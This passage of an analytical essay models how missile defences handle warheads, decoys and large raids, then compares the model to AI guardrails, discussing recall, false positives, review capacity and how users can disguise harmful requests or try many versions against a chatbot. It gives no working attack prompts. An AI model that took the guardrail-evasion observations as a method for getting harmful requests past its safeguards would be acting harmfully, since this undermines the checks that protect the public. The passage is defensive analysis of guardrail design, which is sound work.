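Suppose a defence faces four warheads and 20 decoys. It engages each warhead with probability p_w = 0.95 and each decoy with probability p_d = 0.25. It fires n = 2 interceptors at each object it engages, and each interceptor hits with probability k = 0.6. These values are illustrative. On average, the defence engages 3.8 warheads and five decoys, which takes 2 × 8.8 = 17.6 interceptors. Both interceptors miss with probability 0.4² = 0.16, so the defence stops each warhead with probability 0.95 × 0.84 = 0.798. It stops all four with probability 0.798⁴, or about 41%.

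The defence would need 18 interceptors on average. About one time in ten, it would mistake eight or more of the 20 decoys for warheads and need about 24 interceptors or more. The next table shows several variations of the example.

| Change to the example | Interceptors needed | Chance of stopping all four warheads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 41% |
| 100 decoys instead of 20 | 58 | 41% |
| Lower threshold (p_w = 0.99, p_d = 0.60) | 32 | 48% |
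| Two interceptors at every object | 48 | 50% |
| Four interceptors at each suspected warhead | 35 | 73% |
| Five interceptors at each suspected warhead | 44 | 78% |
| Perfect discrimination, four interceptors each | 16 | 90% |
| Perfect disguise (p_w and p_d both 0.25) | 12 | 0.2% |

Extra decoys don't reduce the chance of success as long as the defence has enough interceptors. With 100 decoys, it would need 58, more than GMD's entire stock. Doubling the interceptors fired at each suspected warhead raises the chance of success far more here than lowering the threshold, because most failures in the original example happen when interceptors miss. But no number of extra interceptors can raise the chance above 0.95⁴, or 81%, because the defence doesn't fire at a warhead it has taken for a decoy.

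If the warheads are perfectly disguised, the defence is as likely to attack a decoy as a warhead. It uses only 12 interceptors but almost certainly lets a warhead through. It could improve its chances by firing at everything, so antisimulation can exhaust a defence even when the sensors work as designed. Lamb and colleagues report that GMD would fire four or five interceptors at each object it couldn't classify, so its 44 interceptors would cover eight to 11 objects.

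All these percentages assume that errors are independent. But a design flaw could make every interceptor miss, and one good disguise could hide all four warheads. Suppose that either every interceptor works, with probability 0.6, or none does. The chance of stopping all four warheads is then 0.6 × 0.95⁴, or 49%, however many interceptors the defence fires. That is higher than 41%, but firing five interceptors at each object no longer raises it to 78%.

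The defence could save interceptors by firing one, checking the result, and firing again only after a miss. With k = 0.6, it would use an average of 1.4 interceptors per object instead of two, and in the example it would need about 12 instead of 18 for the same chance of success. This requires time for a second shot and sensors that can confirm a hit. No GMD test has used this method.

### Too many real missiles

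An attacker can also overwhelm a defence without using decoys, by launching more missiles than the defence can stop. JASON calls this the technically simplest countermeasure. If GMD fired four interceptors at each warhead, its 44 interceptors would run out after 11 warheads. Perfect discrimination would not help, because every target would be a real warhead.

In a large raid on 13 April 2024, Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, along with drones and cruise missiles. About half of the ballistic missiles failed on their own. Of the remaining 60, roughly ten hit their targets and perhaps ten more landed too far from their targets to count as hits, so Lamb and colleagues estimated that the defenders intercepted 60% to 80% of the 60. Iran had given advance warning, so Israel and its partners had time to prepare.

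According to Collins, Iran fired more than 200 ballistic missiles on 1 October 2024, then attacked again during the 12-day war of June 2025 and in March 2026. He says the defenders defeated these attacks, saved many lives, and used "hundreds" of interceptors from one American system, THAAD, to defend Israel. He doesn't give an exact number or a breakdown by raid. The test office is more cautious, saying Patriot showed "some capability" against a raid when a salvo was fired at Al Udeid air base in Qatar during the June 2025 war.

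Firing two interceptors at each missile in a raid of 200 would take 400 interceptors, or fewer if some of the missiles failed in flight. The defence can also choose not to engage some missiles. Israel's Iron Dome, which stops short-range rockets, reportedly destroys 80% to 90% of the rockets it engages but only 40% to 45% of those launched, so it must engage about half. Ignoring the rest saves interceptors and does little harm if those rockets are heading for open ground.

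These raids are better evidence of how defences cope with large numbers of missiles than of how well they tell warheads from decoys in space. Most of the defensive systems work inside the atmosphere, and public accounts don't show how well any of them separated warheads from decoys. The missiles were also slower than ICBMs and carried conventional explosives. Stopping 80% of them can be a success, but a defence with an independent 80% chance of stopping each of ten nuclear missiles would stop all ten only 11% of the time.

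### How far the comparison with guardrails goes

In the interceptor model, p_w corresponds to a guardrail's recall and p_d to its false positive rate. The stock of interceptors corresponds to the capacity for resource-intensive checks or human review. The formula for interceptors also gives the average number of reviews when n reviewers examine each flagged item. In the example, 3.8 of the 8.8 objects engaged are warheads, a precision of 43%. Adding decoys lowers precision, as a lower base rate does for a guardrail.

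But an operator can check a text again at little cost, and the text is still there afterwards. GMD's current interceptors cost about $70 million each, so the 18 in the example would cost about $1.3 billion. The defence can't use any of them twice, and it has less than half an hour to decide. A guardrail's overload usually ends when traffic falls or more machines start up, whereas replacement interceptors have to be manufactured.

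A false alarm in missile defence also only wastes an interceptor on a decoy, while a false alarm from a guardrail can block a vaccine researcher who did nothing wrong. A missile defence could therefore reasonably fire at every doubtful object if it had enough interceptors, but a guardrail couldn't reasonably block every doubtful request, even with unlimited computing power.

Most of the decoys that guardrails face are accidental, and operators can reduce the problem by verifying users, an option missile defences don't have. But whether an object contains a warhead is a matter of fact, while people can disagree about whether a text is harmful even after reading all of it.

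Guardrail developers can also learn from experience much faster than missile-defence developers. Testers sent Anthropic's guardrails hundreds of thousands of queries, while GMD's developers had only 20 intercept tests in 25 years. But attackers can learn faster too, since anyone with an account can try many versions of a request on a chatbot, while a country can't rehearse a nuclear attack against the real defence.

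Disguising a harmful request can greatly reduce the quality of the model's answer, but hiding a warhead in a balloon doesn't make the warhead any less destructive. The balloon does use some of the missile's space and weight, and it may fail to open.
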